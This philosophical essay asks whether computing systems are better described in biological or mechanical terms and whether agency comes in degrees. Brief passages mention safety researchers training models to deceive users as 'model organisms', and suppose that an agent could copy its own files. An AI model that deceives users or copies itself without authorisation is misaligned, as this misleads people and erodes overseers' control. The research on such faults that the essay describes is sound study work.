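# Biological and mechanical descriptions of computing systems, and whether agency comes in degrees

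## The two questions and the terms they need

A mechanical description of a computing system covers its designed parts, their arrangement and the function its maker gave it. A biological description uses the terms of growth, evolution, adaptation, organism or ecosystem. Computers are ordinarily explained mechanically, and for a pocket calculator that is enough. Some scientists and engineers think mechanical description fails for very large systems, which thousands of people have built over decades and no one understands as a whole, and that biological concepts fit those systems better. Their critics regard the biological words as loose metaphor.

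A second dispute concerns agency, the capacity to act towards goals. Adult humans have it, stones do not, and infants, insects, bacteria, companies and the software that technology firms now sell as "AI agents" fall somewhere in between. Theorists disagree about whether a definite condition separates agents from everything else or whether agency is only a matter of degree.

The two disputes are separate, but they are easy to confuse because the agents people know best are alive. The examples of a forest and a thermostat show the difference.

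A wild forest grows, burns, fills its gaps with new species and changes over millennia as those species evolve. Nobody designed it, so an account of its designed parts would be useless. But few people would say that the forest as a whole acts towards goals. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, describe an account of minimal agency by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which first requires a system to be an individual, perhaps with a lasting boundary between it and its surroundings. It is unclear whether a forest meets this condition, because it gradually gives way to scrub and its trees are already individuals. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, notes a similar difficulty with insect colonies and films of microbes, which biologists can count either as one organism or as a population of many. Someone might still argue that a forest is an agent, but they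 would need to point to more than its growth and evolution.

Nothing in a household thermostat grows or evolves, and an engineer can follow every step from the temperature sensor to the switch. Yet one can explain it by a goal and still predict its behavior correctly. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, gives such an explanation: the thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch was the way to raise it. So a person can consistently describe software as an ecosystem and deny that it is an agent, or call a program an agent while describing it entirely as a machine.

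### Machines, organisms and ecosystems

People often explain machines and organisms in terms of each other because the two have much in common. Nicholson observes that both are bounded physical systems that obey natural laws and turn energy into work. Both also have an internal structure of different parts that work together towards some end.

A machine's purpose is extrinsic, meaning that a maker or user assigns it and benefits from the machine's operation. An organism's purpose is intrinsic because it serves the organism's own continued existence. Nicholson borrows an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which benefits the elephant. The pump in an air conditioner circulates cooling fluid, which helps the air conditioner work and so benefits its owner. An organism can also have both kinds of purpose, as when farmers use domesticated animals and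 plants for their own ends.

Machines and living cells also get their parts in different ways. A machine's parts exist before the machine does, and the designer decides in advance what each is for. When one fails, someone outside the machine has to notice and replace it. The parts of a living cell produce and maintain one another, which theorists call organisational closure.

Nicholson was writing against biologists who treat organisms as machines, but the same list applies to anyone who wants to treat a machine as an organism. The full claim, that the system has purposes of its own and that its parts make and repair each other, would be a strong one. Most biological descriptions of software make a weaker claim. Saying that a program evolves means, roughly, that variants of it arise and that some last and spread while others disappear, which doesn't require the program to have a purpose.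 Calling a collection of programs an ecosystem means that separate units compete and depend on one another, which could be true even if none of them were anything like an organism.

### Metaphor, model and literal claim

It can be hard to tell how literally someone means the claim that one thing is another. *Brains as Computers* (Brette, 2022) discusses the claim that the brain is a computer, meaning a programmable machine. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield meant it literally, since he believed that the mind programs the brain. Few neuroscientists now share this view of the mind, but neuroscientists still write about the brain's algorithms, codes and hardware. They are using metaphor, in which the writer treats the brain as a computer because it is useful to do so, usually without announcing a comparison. In an analogy, the writer states the comparison openly.

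Whether a literal claim is true depends on how its terms are defined. If a computer is any physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function, then brains may qualify. Brette objects that a large enough heap of unassembled electronic components would also qualify.

Camp (2020), in *Imaginative Frames for Scientific Inquiry*, explains that a person who hears a metaphor takes the most prominent and explanatory features of one thing and looks for matches in the other. The matched features then become more prominent, but they need not fit together. When Othello calls Desdemona "false as water", he suggests that she is formless, reflects whatever is around her and may be poisonous. These features do not form a single picture, but that does not weaken the line. Analogy is stricter, because the structure of the first thing has to carry over consistently to the second, and a known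 failure on a relevant point counts against the whole comparison.

A scientific model is a construction that people use to study the world, knowing that it differs from the world in significant ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of scale models in wind tunnels. Similarly, a researcher could apply ecologists' equations for competing species to competing software packages, and judge the model by whether it correctly forecast the number of downloads. The researcher would not have to believe that packages are alive. "Software is an ecosystem", as a literal claim, is false if software does not meet the definition of an ecosystem. As a metaphor, it can mislead people by drawing their attention to the wrong features, but a single counterexample would not refute it.

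### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied the usual vocabulary for describing one system in several ways. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asks how an opponent might predict a chess-playing computer's next move.

The opponent could start from the computer's exact physical state and the laws of nature, and trace the energy of the input through the circuits to the printed reply. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It would work in principle, but a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to try. People mostly use it for breakdowns, because they need it to predict that a computer won't reply when it is unplugged or flooded.

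From the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes that every part does its job. An opponent who knew the program could work out the move by following its instructions. Depending on the level of description, the smallest parts may be strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. At every level, the prediction fails if something malfunctions.

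The intentional stance adds the assumption that the design is good. The opponent asks what the most rational move would be, given the goal of checkmate, the rules of chess and the information the computer has about the board, and expects the computer to make it. Such predictions are precarious because they fail wherever the program has a weakness and give no clear answer when several moves are equally good. But Dennett thought they were the only practical way to play against the best programs of 1971, which had become too complex for their own designers to follow from the design stance.

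One person can use all three stances on the same computer without contradiction, taking the intentional stance when playing against it, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that one can predict the computer by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and left open whether it really has any. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further, holding that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. The observer chooses whether to adopt the stance, but for Dennett it is an objective fact whether the resulting predictions come true.

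An obvious objection is that this includes everything. A lectern, for example, behaves as if it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that ascribing this belief and desire to the lectern adds nothing, because everyone already knew it would stay put.

The three stances do not match the division between mechanical and biological description. Dennett applies the design stance to alarm clocks, but also to hearts, kidneys and the gardener's rule that heavy pruning brings denser foliage. Mechanical description is narrower than the design stance because it includes a maker who assigned the functions. Whether the intentional stance works does not depend on what a system is made of or where it came from.

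### What counts as an agent

Computer scientists tend to define "agent" broadly. A textbook by Mackworth and Poole, which Symons and Abumusab quote, defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, and its examples include worms, thermostats, airplanes, companies and countries. The account that became standard in analytic philosophy after Anscombe and Davidson makes agency depend on intention, which excludes much of that list.

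The philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed a way to keep such meanings apart at a symposium in May 2026, which Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, records. Sebo distinguished three levels, each of which includes the one before:

- Minimal agency is goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. A wide range of living things have it.
- Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the agent represents the world and pursues the outcomes it prefers.
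- Rational agency adds reflection on those states: the agent can assess itself and revise its beliefs and desires in the light of reasons. Sebo associates this level most closely with adult humans.

Sebo advised asking which of these capacities matters for the problem at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

### Threshold, degree and dimension

According to the threshold view, a definite condition or set of conditions separates agents from everything else, so a thing either is an agent or isn't. Much of the argument among defenders of thresholds is about how demanding the conditions should be. They may be very demanding. Symons and Abumusab, who reject the threshold view, cite the philosopher Himma, who holds that agency presupposes consciousness. The conditions may also be weak enough for a single cell to meet.

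On the degree view, a system can be more or less of an agent, and no dividing line between agents and non-agents is special. Tallness also comes in degrees. Some people are plainly tall and others plainly are not, but tallness doesn't begin at a particular height. Facal reports that the ethicist Dominic Martin and the AI safety researcher Tegan Maharaj both spoke of agency this way at the May 2026 symposium.

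A single scale may still be too simple, because agency may have several dimensions, or features that can vary independently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside control. The other three, as *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) summarises them, are efficacy, the ability to act directly on an environment; goal complexity, the ability to break a large aim into smaller ones and carry them out over a long time; and generality, the range of different tasks the system can handle. If one system is more autonomous than another but less general, neither is the greater agent overall unless someone decides how much weight each feature gets. Mathematicians call such a ranking, in which only some pairs are comparable, a partial order. *Active Inference* (2026) criticises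 linear "levels" of autonomy because they imply one spectrum where there are several.

The choice affects how to read experiments. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as continuous and dependent on several factors. Its scenarios vary autonomy but not efficacy, generality or goal complexity, so "greater agency" in that study means only greater autonomy.

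Someone could also combine these views, holding that nothing is an agent until it meets some minimum, and that agents above the minimum differ by degree along several dimensions. Sebo's three levels could be thresholds or labels for ranges on a continuum.

### Four test cases

A thermostat, a bacterium, a large old software system and a language-model agent make the disagreements concrete, because the definitions above sort them differently.

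*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains why a thermostat is a borderline case. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes it as a device, "keep the temperature close to the setting" describes it as an agent, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. For a falling stone, the physical description is better, because Newtonian physics gives the stone's curved path directly, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the path unexplained. Dennett points out that the thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other equipment, which makes it doubtful that the thermostat has any beliefs about heat.

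A bacterium has no maker and builds and replaces its own parts, so it has organisational closure and, by Nicholson's criterion, a purpose of its own. Bacteria have no brain, but many swim towards food and away from poisons. Nobody supposes that they revise their desires in the light of reasons. A bacterium therefore meets the lower thresholds for agency but not the higher ones.

One example of a large old software system is the program that keeps a big bank's accounts, with sections that date from the 1970s and later additions by thousands of programmers, most of whom have left. Somebody wrote each line for a purpose, as a mechanical description requires, but no living person could give that description in full. Dennett considered a similar case in 1981, the time-sharing system, which lets many people use one computer at once. He imagines an objector who grants that even the cleverest engineers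 may be unable to think clearly about such a system without talk of asking, telling, trying and wanting, but replies that this is a fact about the engineers' limits, not about the system. Someone could make the same objection to the claim that old software has become too complex for the language of machinery.

A language-model agent is a large language model with tools and a memory, which a user sets to work on tasks over many steps. The model itself is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. An agent asked to repair a faulty program may read the code, write a correction, run the tests and start again if they fail. Engineers designed the training process, but the agent's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Orseau and colleagues describe a similar situation in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description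 of the network that picks its moves would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, and would be far longer than the description "it wants to win".

Facal reports that speakers at the May 2026 symposium disagreed about such systems. The philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre accepted that they interact and adapt, but pointed out that other people assign their goals. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denied that large language models have any beliefs, desires or intentions. Maharaj's indicators of agency were technical, such as long-term planning and direct impact on the world, and a language-model agent can show these whether or not it has a mind.

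## Arguments for and against describing computing systems biologically

People who recommend describing computers biologically hold very different positions. The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman asks engineers to borrow biologists' methods. The biologist Michael Levin treats the vocabularies of machinery and of mind as tools, and judges them by what people can do with them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a research leader at Google, holds that life is literally a form of computation. William Haseltine, a former Harvard professor who founded several biotechnology companies, holds that AI is literally alive. Arbesman's claim is the easiest to defend and Haseltine's the hardest, and an objection that refutes Haseltine's claim may not apply to Arbesman's.

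### Studying software as biologists study organisms

Arbesman makes the case in *Overcomplicated* (2016), a book about technology that even its makers no longer fully understand. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Large systems grow by accretion. Engineers add new layers to old ones and seldom dare to remove anything.
2. The parts become interconnected, so a change in one place has effects in distant places.
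3. The world contains many rare cases, and a system that people rely on has to handle them, often with a special rule for each.
4. A system with these features ends up beyond any one person's understanding, including that of the people who built it.
5. Biologists have long studied systems that they did not design and cannot grasp as a whole. They observe, collect oddities, and intervene to see what happens.
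6. So engineers should study large computing systems in the same way.

Programmers of a bank's accounts system have to allow for rare cases, such as an account opened on 29 February, a customer who dies halfway through a transfer, or a country that replaces its currency, because a bank with millions of accounts meets some unusual case every day. After forty years the special rules may make up much of the program, and a programmer who deletes an apparently useless one may discover that a monthly report depended on it. Arbesman thinks that such systems call for more of the biologist's patience for detail and exceptions, which he contrasts with the physicist's search for a few simple laws. On this approach, an unexpected failure is useful evidence because it can reveal a connection that nobody knew about.

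The fourth premise by itself gives little support for describing computing systems biologically. No single person understands every part of an airliner either, but manufacturers can still describe it mechanically because they divide the work among teams. Arbesman's argument works only if the parts are so densely connected that no division of labour works, which will be true of only some systems.

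Engineers also have the advantage over biologists that they can read a program's source code, copy it exactly, run the copy on the same input a thousand times, halt it at any line, and change one instruction and then undo the change. A biologist who wants two identical mice has to settle for closely inbred ones. Exact copying makes tinkering more informative than it is in biology, because the engineer always has an unaltered copy for comparison. This is a reason to doubt that biological methods are only a second best for people who cannot look up the design.

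However, a copy of the code does not include everything that determines how a system behaves. The bank's program also depends on decades of stored data, the timing of thousands of simultaneous requests, and other companies' programs. Code can also be readable without being understood, since anyone with a neural network's file can read all of its billions of numbers without learning what any of them is for. The readability of code is therefore a good objection to describing ordinary programs biologically, but a much weaker one for neural networks.

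The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to any talk of programs as if they were alive. In *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1988), he asked teachers to replace the word "bug" with "error", because "bug" suggests something that crept in by itself rather than a mistake the programmer made. He also wanted people to stop describing parts of programs as wanting, knowing or expecting things. He argued that someone who pictures a program as a character follows it step by step through time and so thinks about one run, but most programs have far more possible runs than anyone could follow. He wanted programmers to treat the program's text as a mathematical formula and prove from it that every run would meet the specification.

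Dijkstra also observed that changing a single bit, the smallest possible change to a digital system, can have drastic effects. This counts against tinkering. If a bridge holds under loads of ten and twelve tonnes, an engineer can reasonably expect it to hold under eleven, but a program that works on inputs of ten and twelve may still crash on eleven.

Dijkstra's method is better than tinkering for a new program with a precise specification, if people can carry it out. But the old bank program has no accurate full specification, because either nobody wrote one or it went out of date decades ago. Engineers have to find out what the program does before they can prove anything interesting about it, and Arbesman's methods suit that job. Dijkstra's complaint about words still applies, because customers who are told that a company's billing system "evolved" a fault may not ask which manager cancelled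 the testing.

Other fields also rely on observation and tinkering, though. Archaeologists, geologists and garage mechanics all work on things they did not design and for which the records are incomplete. Arbesman's argument gives a good reason to study large systems empirically. Showing that engineers need biology in particular would require an example of something they learned by using a specific biological concept.

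### Levin's pluralism

Levin runs a laboratory at Tufts University that studies cells and tissues as if they had goals, memories and preferences. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin argues that when scientists call something a machine, or say that it learns, they are proposing that a certain set of tools will work for interacting with it. In Levin's view, people can only find out whether such a proposal is good by trying it, and no single set of tools has turned out to work best for every system and every purpose. Levin concludes that scientists should stop asking whether a thing really is a machine, and should instead say which tools they plan to use on it and test how well those tools work.

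Levin arranges systems along a "spectrum of persuadability", according to what it takes to change their behaviour. The spectrum has four landmarks:

- A mechanical clock responds only to physical rewiring.
- A thermostat has a goal that a person can reset directly, without touching the wiring.
- A dog responds to training, and the trainer need not know anything about neurons.
- A rational being that can think about its own thoughts responds to teaching, argument, psychoanalysis or love.

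Mechanical metaphors become less useful towards the far end of the spectrum. We have to find out by experiment where a system belongs, and the answer may depend on the experimenter's purpose. An orthopaedic surgeon does well to treat a patient's body as a mechanical device, but the same approach would serve a psychotherapist badly. A language-model agent would also appear at several points, because a technician replaces its chips, a developer trains it with rewards, and a user explains what to do. The fact that explanation works puts the agent surprisingly near the far end, even for people who are sure that it has no mind. A system's place on the spectrum therefore tells us which techniques work on it, but not what is going on inside it.

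Levin rejects the slogan "living things are machines". Mechanical thinking led to vaccines and joint surgery, but Levin thinks medicine has already made the easy gains from it. He argues that further progress requires working with what cells can learn and the goals they can pursue, as well as adjusting genes and proteins one at a time.

Levin puts more effort into criticizing the opposite slogan, "living things are not machines". He argues that its defenders seldom say whether "machine" means the devices of the last century or everything engineers could ever build. They have no good way to classify a being made half of human cells and half of circuitry. They accept that evolution produced minds by trial and error, but do not explain why engineers could not use the same process. And if a charming alien turned out to be metallic, they would have to decide whether its abilities or its origins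 mattered more.

Levin's most unusual claim is that even machines are not machines in the usual sense. People who built a device and know its parts may still not know everything it can do, and Levin says that even simple algorithms have unexpected abilities. Defenders of life's uniqueness accept their opponents' main premise when they insist that organisms are more than their parts but assume that machines are not. Levin mostly agrees with the more modest slogan that life is not like *today's* machines, but expects it to go out of date quickly.

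All of this depends on results, which can favour one vocabulary over another only if the two lead people to do or expect different things. Suppose a researcher changes the voltages across the membranes of an animal's cells, and the animal regrows a limb in a new shape. Levin might say the researcher rewrote the tissue's goal, while a molecular biologist might say the voltage switched certain genes on. Both descriptions fit the result. It would favour Levin's only if thinking in terms of goals had led researchers to try an experiment that molecular biologists would not have tried, or to predict the outcome from less information.

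Levin believes it has, but other biologists are unconvinced. Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin’s New Paradigm Biology* (2024) summarises a harsh critique by the biologist Johannes Jaeger, who thinks Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in animal development and especially in evolution. If Jaeger is right, pluralism could still be a sensible policy, but its best-known success would be less impressive.

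Levin has also begun to make claims that are hard to reconcile with pluralism. In *Ingressing Minds*, Levin (2026) proposes that non-physical patterns shape both organisms and machines, and that some of these patterns are kinds of minds, on the same spectrum as mathematical truths. That sounds like a claim about what really exists, which is the sort of claim Levin urged people to give up when arguing for pluralism. Perhaps Levin would call the patterns one more metaphor to try out, since the proposal comes with a research programme. Readers can accept the pluralism without believing in the patterns.

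### Neural networks as "model organisms"

Even a productive term can lead to an unjustified inference. Biologists call mice, zebrafish and fruit flies model organisms because they study them partly to learn about other species, including humans. In 2024 a group writing in *Nature Communications* proposed that deep neural networks are "different model organisms" with visual abilities relevant to our own. The psychologist Marc Coutanche objects to this usage in *Reserve the term 'model organism' for biological systems* (2026), an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. He argues that calling computer models organisms gives them the same standing as laboratory animals, which could distort funding priorities, and that it disregards the explanatory power of shared evolutionary history. He does not want researchers to stop comparing computer models with brains, as they have done for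 decades.

Shared ancestry gives scientists a reason to expect a similarity before they have checked for it. Mice and humans inherited much of their visual system from a common ancestor, so a discovery about one is some evidence about the other. A network that recognises faces as well as a person does may do it in a completely different way, so researchers have to establish each similarity separately. Even among animals, shared ancestry is not enough. Kaplan points out in *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience* that findings carry over to humans only if the animal is representative, and that neuroscientists rarely choose their animals mainly for being representative.

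Good performance can be misleading, as an experiment with a simulated fly shows. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a nematode worm's nervous system to a model of a fly's body. The worm's network received the fly's sensory signals, and an artificial neural network learned by trial and error to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically, but the researchers learned nothing about worms or flies from it, presumably because the trained network could compensate for the mismatched nervous system. Someone who judged the model by its walk would have called it a success, so anyone following Levin's advice to judge by results needs to choose those results carefully.

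There is still a case for the term "model organism". Downes (2026) quotes an article that urges neuroscientists to use AI models as "model organisms that we can perturb and evolve", instead of as finished models of the brain. Researchers can interfere with a network more freely than with a mouse, which makes the network easier to study but no more like a brain. AI safety researchers have a better claim to the term. They use it for models that they train to have a fault, such as deceiving users, so that they can study the fault. Similar designs and training methods give them some reason to expect findings about one neural network to apply to another, much as common ancestry gives biologists reason to generalize from one species to another.

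### Life as a form of computation

A description meant literally has to be true, not just useful. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, Agüera y Arcas starts from the mathematician John von Neumann's outline of how a machine could reproduce. The machine needs a tape of coded instructions, parts that read the tape and build a new machine from it, and parts that copy the tape for the new machine. Cells do something very similar with DNA. For example, when the next three letters are CGA, the cell adds the amino acid arginine to the protein it is building. Agüera y Arcas therefore says that DNA is literally a program.

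The other premise is that computation does not depend on particular hardware. It needs no central processor, binary arithmetic or logic gates, and any computer can emulate any other, though perhaps extremely slowly. So a cell can be a computer without resembling an electronic one. Agüera y Arcas admits that the differences are large. The human body contains roughly 300 quintillion ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, and they all work at once and somewhat randomly. Engineers, by contrast, design logic gates to be 99.99 percent reliable. But modern AI also uses randomness and does many calculations in parallel, so neither feature shows that cells do not compute.

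If Agüera y Arcas is right, living things compute, but it does not follow that everything that computes is alive. A payroll program reads and executes coded instructions, and that is no reason to call it an organism. The argument directly supports describing organisms in the language of computing. It supports describing computers in the language of biology only indirectly, by suggesting that the two kinds of system have enough in common for biological concepts to be worth trying on computers.

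The argument from computation to life needs the further premise that anything that carries out the right computation is alive. Emulation makes this premise hard to judge. A computer that emulates another computer adding two numbers does add them, but a computer that simulates a storm produces no rain. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine first ran in 1994, as a pattern of 6,329 cells on a simulated grid with an instruction tape 145,315 cells long, and it took 63 billion steps to build its copy. The run produced a second pattern but not a second computer. Someone who defines life by self-reproducing organisation might accept that the patterns were alive, but someone who defines it by metabolism would object that they took in no matter or energy, and that the computer used all the electricity.

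In a later experiment, described in Noema's *The Prospect of ‘More Than Human’ Intelligence*, researchers at Google filled a simulated world with random tapes in a very simple programming language. After millions of interactions, tapes that copied themselves began to appear. This is good evidence that self-reproduction can arise inside a computer without anyone planning it. However, the researchers did design the language and the simulated world, and commercial software does not come about this way.

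### Haseltine's four conditions

Haseltine (2026), in *A New Form Of Life*, argues in the opposite direction, from a definition of life to a conclusion about machines. By this definition, a living system reproduces, creates variants, selects among them and uses energy from its environment to do so. Haseltine claims that AI does all four and is therefore alive. The definition does not require carbon, cells, a nervous system or pain. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute the definition or show that AI fails one of its conditions.

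Reproduction is the most doubtful of the four. Haseltine's example is the virus, whose genome does nothing on its own but, once inside a cell, directs the cell's machinery to make copies of it. With an AI model, an operator decides to copy the file, and the numbers in it do not direct the server to copy them. Engineers who want a better model often train a new one, which may share data, code and design with its predecessor but is not a copy of it. A language-model agent with access to its own files could in principle give the copying command itself, which would be much closer to what a virus does.

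AI models vary because engineers change their data, design or training. Viruses vary because of copying errors, whereas computers normally copy files exactly. This difference is not a serious problem for Haseltine, since selection can work on variation from any source as long as descendants inherit it. Language models can also give different answers when asked the same question again, and according to *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, the study of artificial life offers a suitable framework for thinking about such unrepeatable systems. But this variation is lost unless somebody trains a later model on the answers.

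Selection occurs too, because companies keep the models that do well and retire the others. The dispute is over who does the selecting. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that announces an era of "evolvable AI", which might bring about a kind of transition that has happened only seven or eight times in nearly four billion years. The philosopher Maarten Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that in cutting-edge development methods, people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage, so this is domesticated evolution, like the breeding of livestock. Haseltine once drew a similar contrast in *How Agentic AI Is Challenging the Boundaries of Life, Intelligence and Innovation*, writing that biology selects for survival, while AI systems optimise for goals that their creators define, such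 as accuracy or engagement.

Cows are alive even though farmers decide which of them breed, so domestication does not rule out life. But cows' being alive does not depend on farmers' choices. If human choice among designs is enough to satisfy the definition, then cars satisfy it too, because factories make millions of them, models vary, buyers prefer some to others, and engines burn fuel. Haseltine could reply that cars don't reproduce themselves, because people make them. For now, the same reply excludes AI models.

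Data centres meet the energy condition because they use large amounts of electricity. Refrigerators and forest fires also use energy, so the condition can help to identify life only in combination with the others.

The definition also fails for some ordinary animals, such as mules, most of which are sterile but plainly alive. The usual repair, which avoids this problem, is to apply the definition to whole lineages instead of individuals. In *AI Is Life*, the astrobiologist Sara Walker similarly counts technology as life, in a literal sense, because it belongs to a lineage that began with the first organisms. But a snail's shell also belongs to a living lineage, and nobody concludes that the shell is alive by itself, so the claim about lineages would not show that any particular AI system is alive.

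Haseltine's claim that AI is alive by "any working definition" that draws on biology is too strong. Dupré (2025), in *The meaning of ‘life’*, describes living systems as processes: they metabolise, stay far from thermodynamic equilibrium, pass through characteristic life cycles and depend on other organisms. An AI model on a disk has no metabolism and stays the same unless someone changes it. Dupré also doubts that anyone will find necessary and sufficient conditions for being alive, which weakens Haseltine's argument because it relies on four such conditions.

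*What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much experts disagree about the definition of life. The group, which includes Levin and Agüera y Arcas, collected definitions from specialists in many fields, used language models to compare them in pairs, and sorted them into clusters. Definitions in one cluster described life in terms of self-sustaining patterns of relationships. The themes blended into one another, and the group concluded that defining life should not be treated as a yes-or-no classification problem. That conclusion needs more support, because opinions can form a continuum even when the things they are about do not. Still, such varied definitions are hard to reconcile with Haseltine's "any".

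### Dependence and purpose

Critics commonly object that AI can't be alive because it runs on hardware and electricity that people provide. Haseltine answers that all life depends on its surroundings. Humans need air, food, a suitable temperature and the Earth's magnetic field, viruses need cells, and machine intelligence needs data centres. This is a good answer to the claim that dependence by itself rules out life. But biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive, partly because a virus relies on the cell for almost all the work. If AI resembles a virus in this respect, the same doubt applies to it.

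AI models also depend on data centres in a different way from how people depend on air and food. People turn air and food into living tissue, but a model does not turn any of the data centre into more of itself or repair the servers. Companies keep a model running because it does work for them, and switch it off when a better one arrives, whereas nobody maintains the atmosphere in return for what humans produce. In Nicholson's terms, the model's purpose is extrinsic, and this is where the comparison with organisms is weakest. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini makes nearly the same distinction between living organisms, which harness energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, and current AI systems, which pursue only goals that others have assigned. But Hossaini does not think the distinction is permanent, and considers the emergence of organism-like agency in digital systems a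 more plausible threat than superintelligence.

A thing can serve an owner and still have purposes of its own, as farm animals do. To answer Nicholson, Haseltine would need to find a part of an AI system that is there because it keeps the system going, and that would go on doing so if no one else benefited. Ordinary computer viruses are a better candidate than the most advanced AI. A computer virus directs its host to copy it, and it may keep spreading after its author has lost interest and against the wishes of the people whose machines it infects. But a person wrote the copying routine for a reason, and the virus neither builds nor repairs the machines it runs on.

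## How technologists' descriptions have changed since the 1940s

Engineers and scientists have compared computing machinery with living things since the first electronic computers. They have meant different things by the comparison, depending on the technology they had in mind, from self-steering torpedoes to language models.

### Purpose and reproduction in the 1940s

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, says this work led to a short essay that helped to found cybernetics, a new field concerned with complex systems. In the essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth classified the behaviour of objects, living or not, only by their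 inputs and outputs. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final relation between the object and another object or event.

Rosenblueth and colleagues called machines such as a torpedo that steers itself towards its target "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that pursuing the target is part of how the torpedo works. A clock does not qualify, although it has a use, because its movement does not head towards any final condition. A gun does not qualify either, because a person can fire it at random. Nicholson uses "intrinsic" for a purpose that serves the system's own continued existence. In that sense the torpedo's purpose is extrinsic, because the torpedo blows itself up when it reaches its goal.

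Rosenblueth and colleagues explained purpose as negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct an object's errors as it moves. If the corrections are too strong, a machine following a moving light may overshoot further each time and finally miss. They noticed very similar behavior in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback. An idea from engineering had led to a hypothesis about an organism, whereas most later comparisons applied ideas about organisms to machines.

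Their classification also combined a threshold with degrees. Behaviour either is purposeful or isn't, but purposeful behaviour can involve more or less prediction. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, and someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the path of the stone as well. The three men thought machines and organisms shared these broad classes of behaviour but differed deeply in structure. The human eye has over a hundred million receptors working side by side, whereas a television of the time scanned a picture point by point, very quickly. So they ascribed purposes to machines without claiming that machines were like organisms inside. The philosopher Richard Taylor titled an early reply *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, and "mechanistic" seems right, because their essay extended mechanical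 description to cover goals.

Five years later, at a symposium in Pasadena, John von Neumann compared computers with organisms more directly. The computers of 1948 had at most tens of thousands of basic parts, while a human brain has roughly ten billion neurons. But a computer had to carry out perhaps a billion steps in sequence, and he estimated that in nearly 30 percent of them a single error could ruin the whole result. No other artefact had to carry out so many steps so reliably. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he argued that this made the comparison with organisms less absurd than the difference in size suggested.

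Reproduction puzzled von Neumann. A machine that builds another machine must contain a full description of it, plus the equipment to carry the description out, so one would expect the product to be simpler than its maker. Yet organisms have offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods evolution produces more complex ones. His answer was a self-reproducing machine with coded instructions. The design avoids circularity because the builder, the copier and their controller exist first, without any description of themselves. Someone then writes that description and inserts it.

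Von Neumann also considered errors in the instructions, which could describe both the machine and an extra device that it makes as a by-product. A random change to the machine's description would usually stop reproduction, like a lethal mutation. If the change was in the device's description, the machine would still reproduce, but it and its descendants would make a different by-product. He concluded that there is a minimum level of complication, below which machines can only build simpler ones and above which complexity can sustain itself or grow. He noted that the comparison with genes is imperfect, because his machine's instructions were complete, whereas a gene probably contains only "general pointers, general cues".

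In the discussion afterwards, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch said he envied von Neumann for having a blueprint of his machines. Biologists had to study something more like an enemy's machine, without knowing exactly what it was supposed to do. This was a fair description of how the two professions differed in 1948, but von Neumann had already suggested a way the difference might disappear. He said nobody could write out everything that counts as a visual resemblance, and that the wiring of the visual brain might be the simplest description of the ability to recognize one. If so, an engineer who built the same network would have its complete wiring diagram but no shorter description of what it does.

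### Objects like cells, and software that grows

By the 1960s people often compared programs, rather than whole machines, with organisms. Object-oriented programming, now one of the most common ways to write software, divides a program into "objects" that keep their own data and respond to messages. Alan Kay, who coined the term, explained its origin in an email published as *Dr. Alan Kay on the Meaning of "Object-Oriented Programming"* (2003). Around 1966 and 1967, at Utah, he thought of objects as "like biological cells and/or individual computers on a network". The influences he listed were mostly technical: the drawing program Sketchpad, the programming language Simula, an unusual Burroughs computer, and the plans for the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. He had also studied biology and mathematics.

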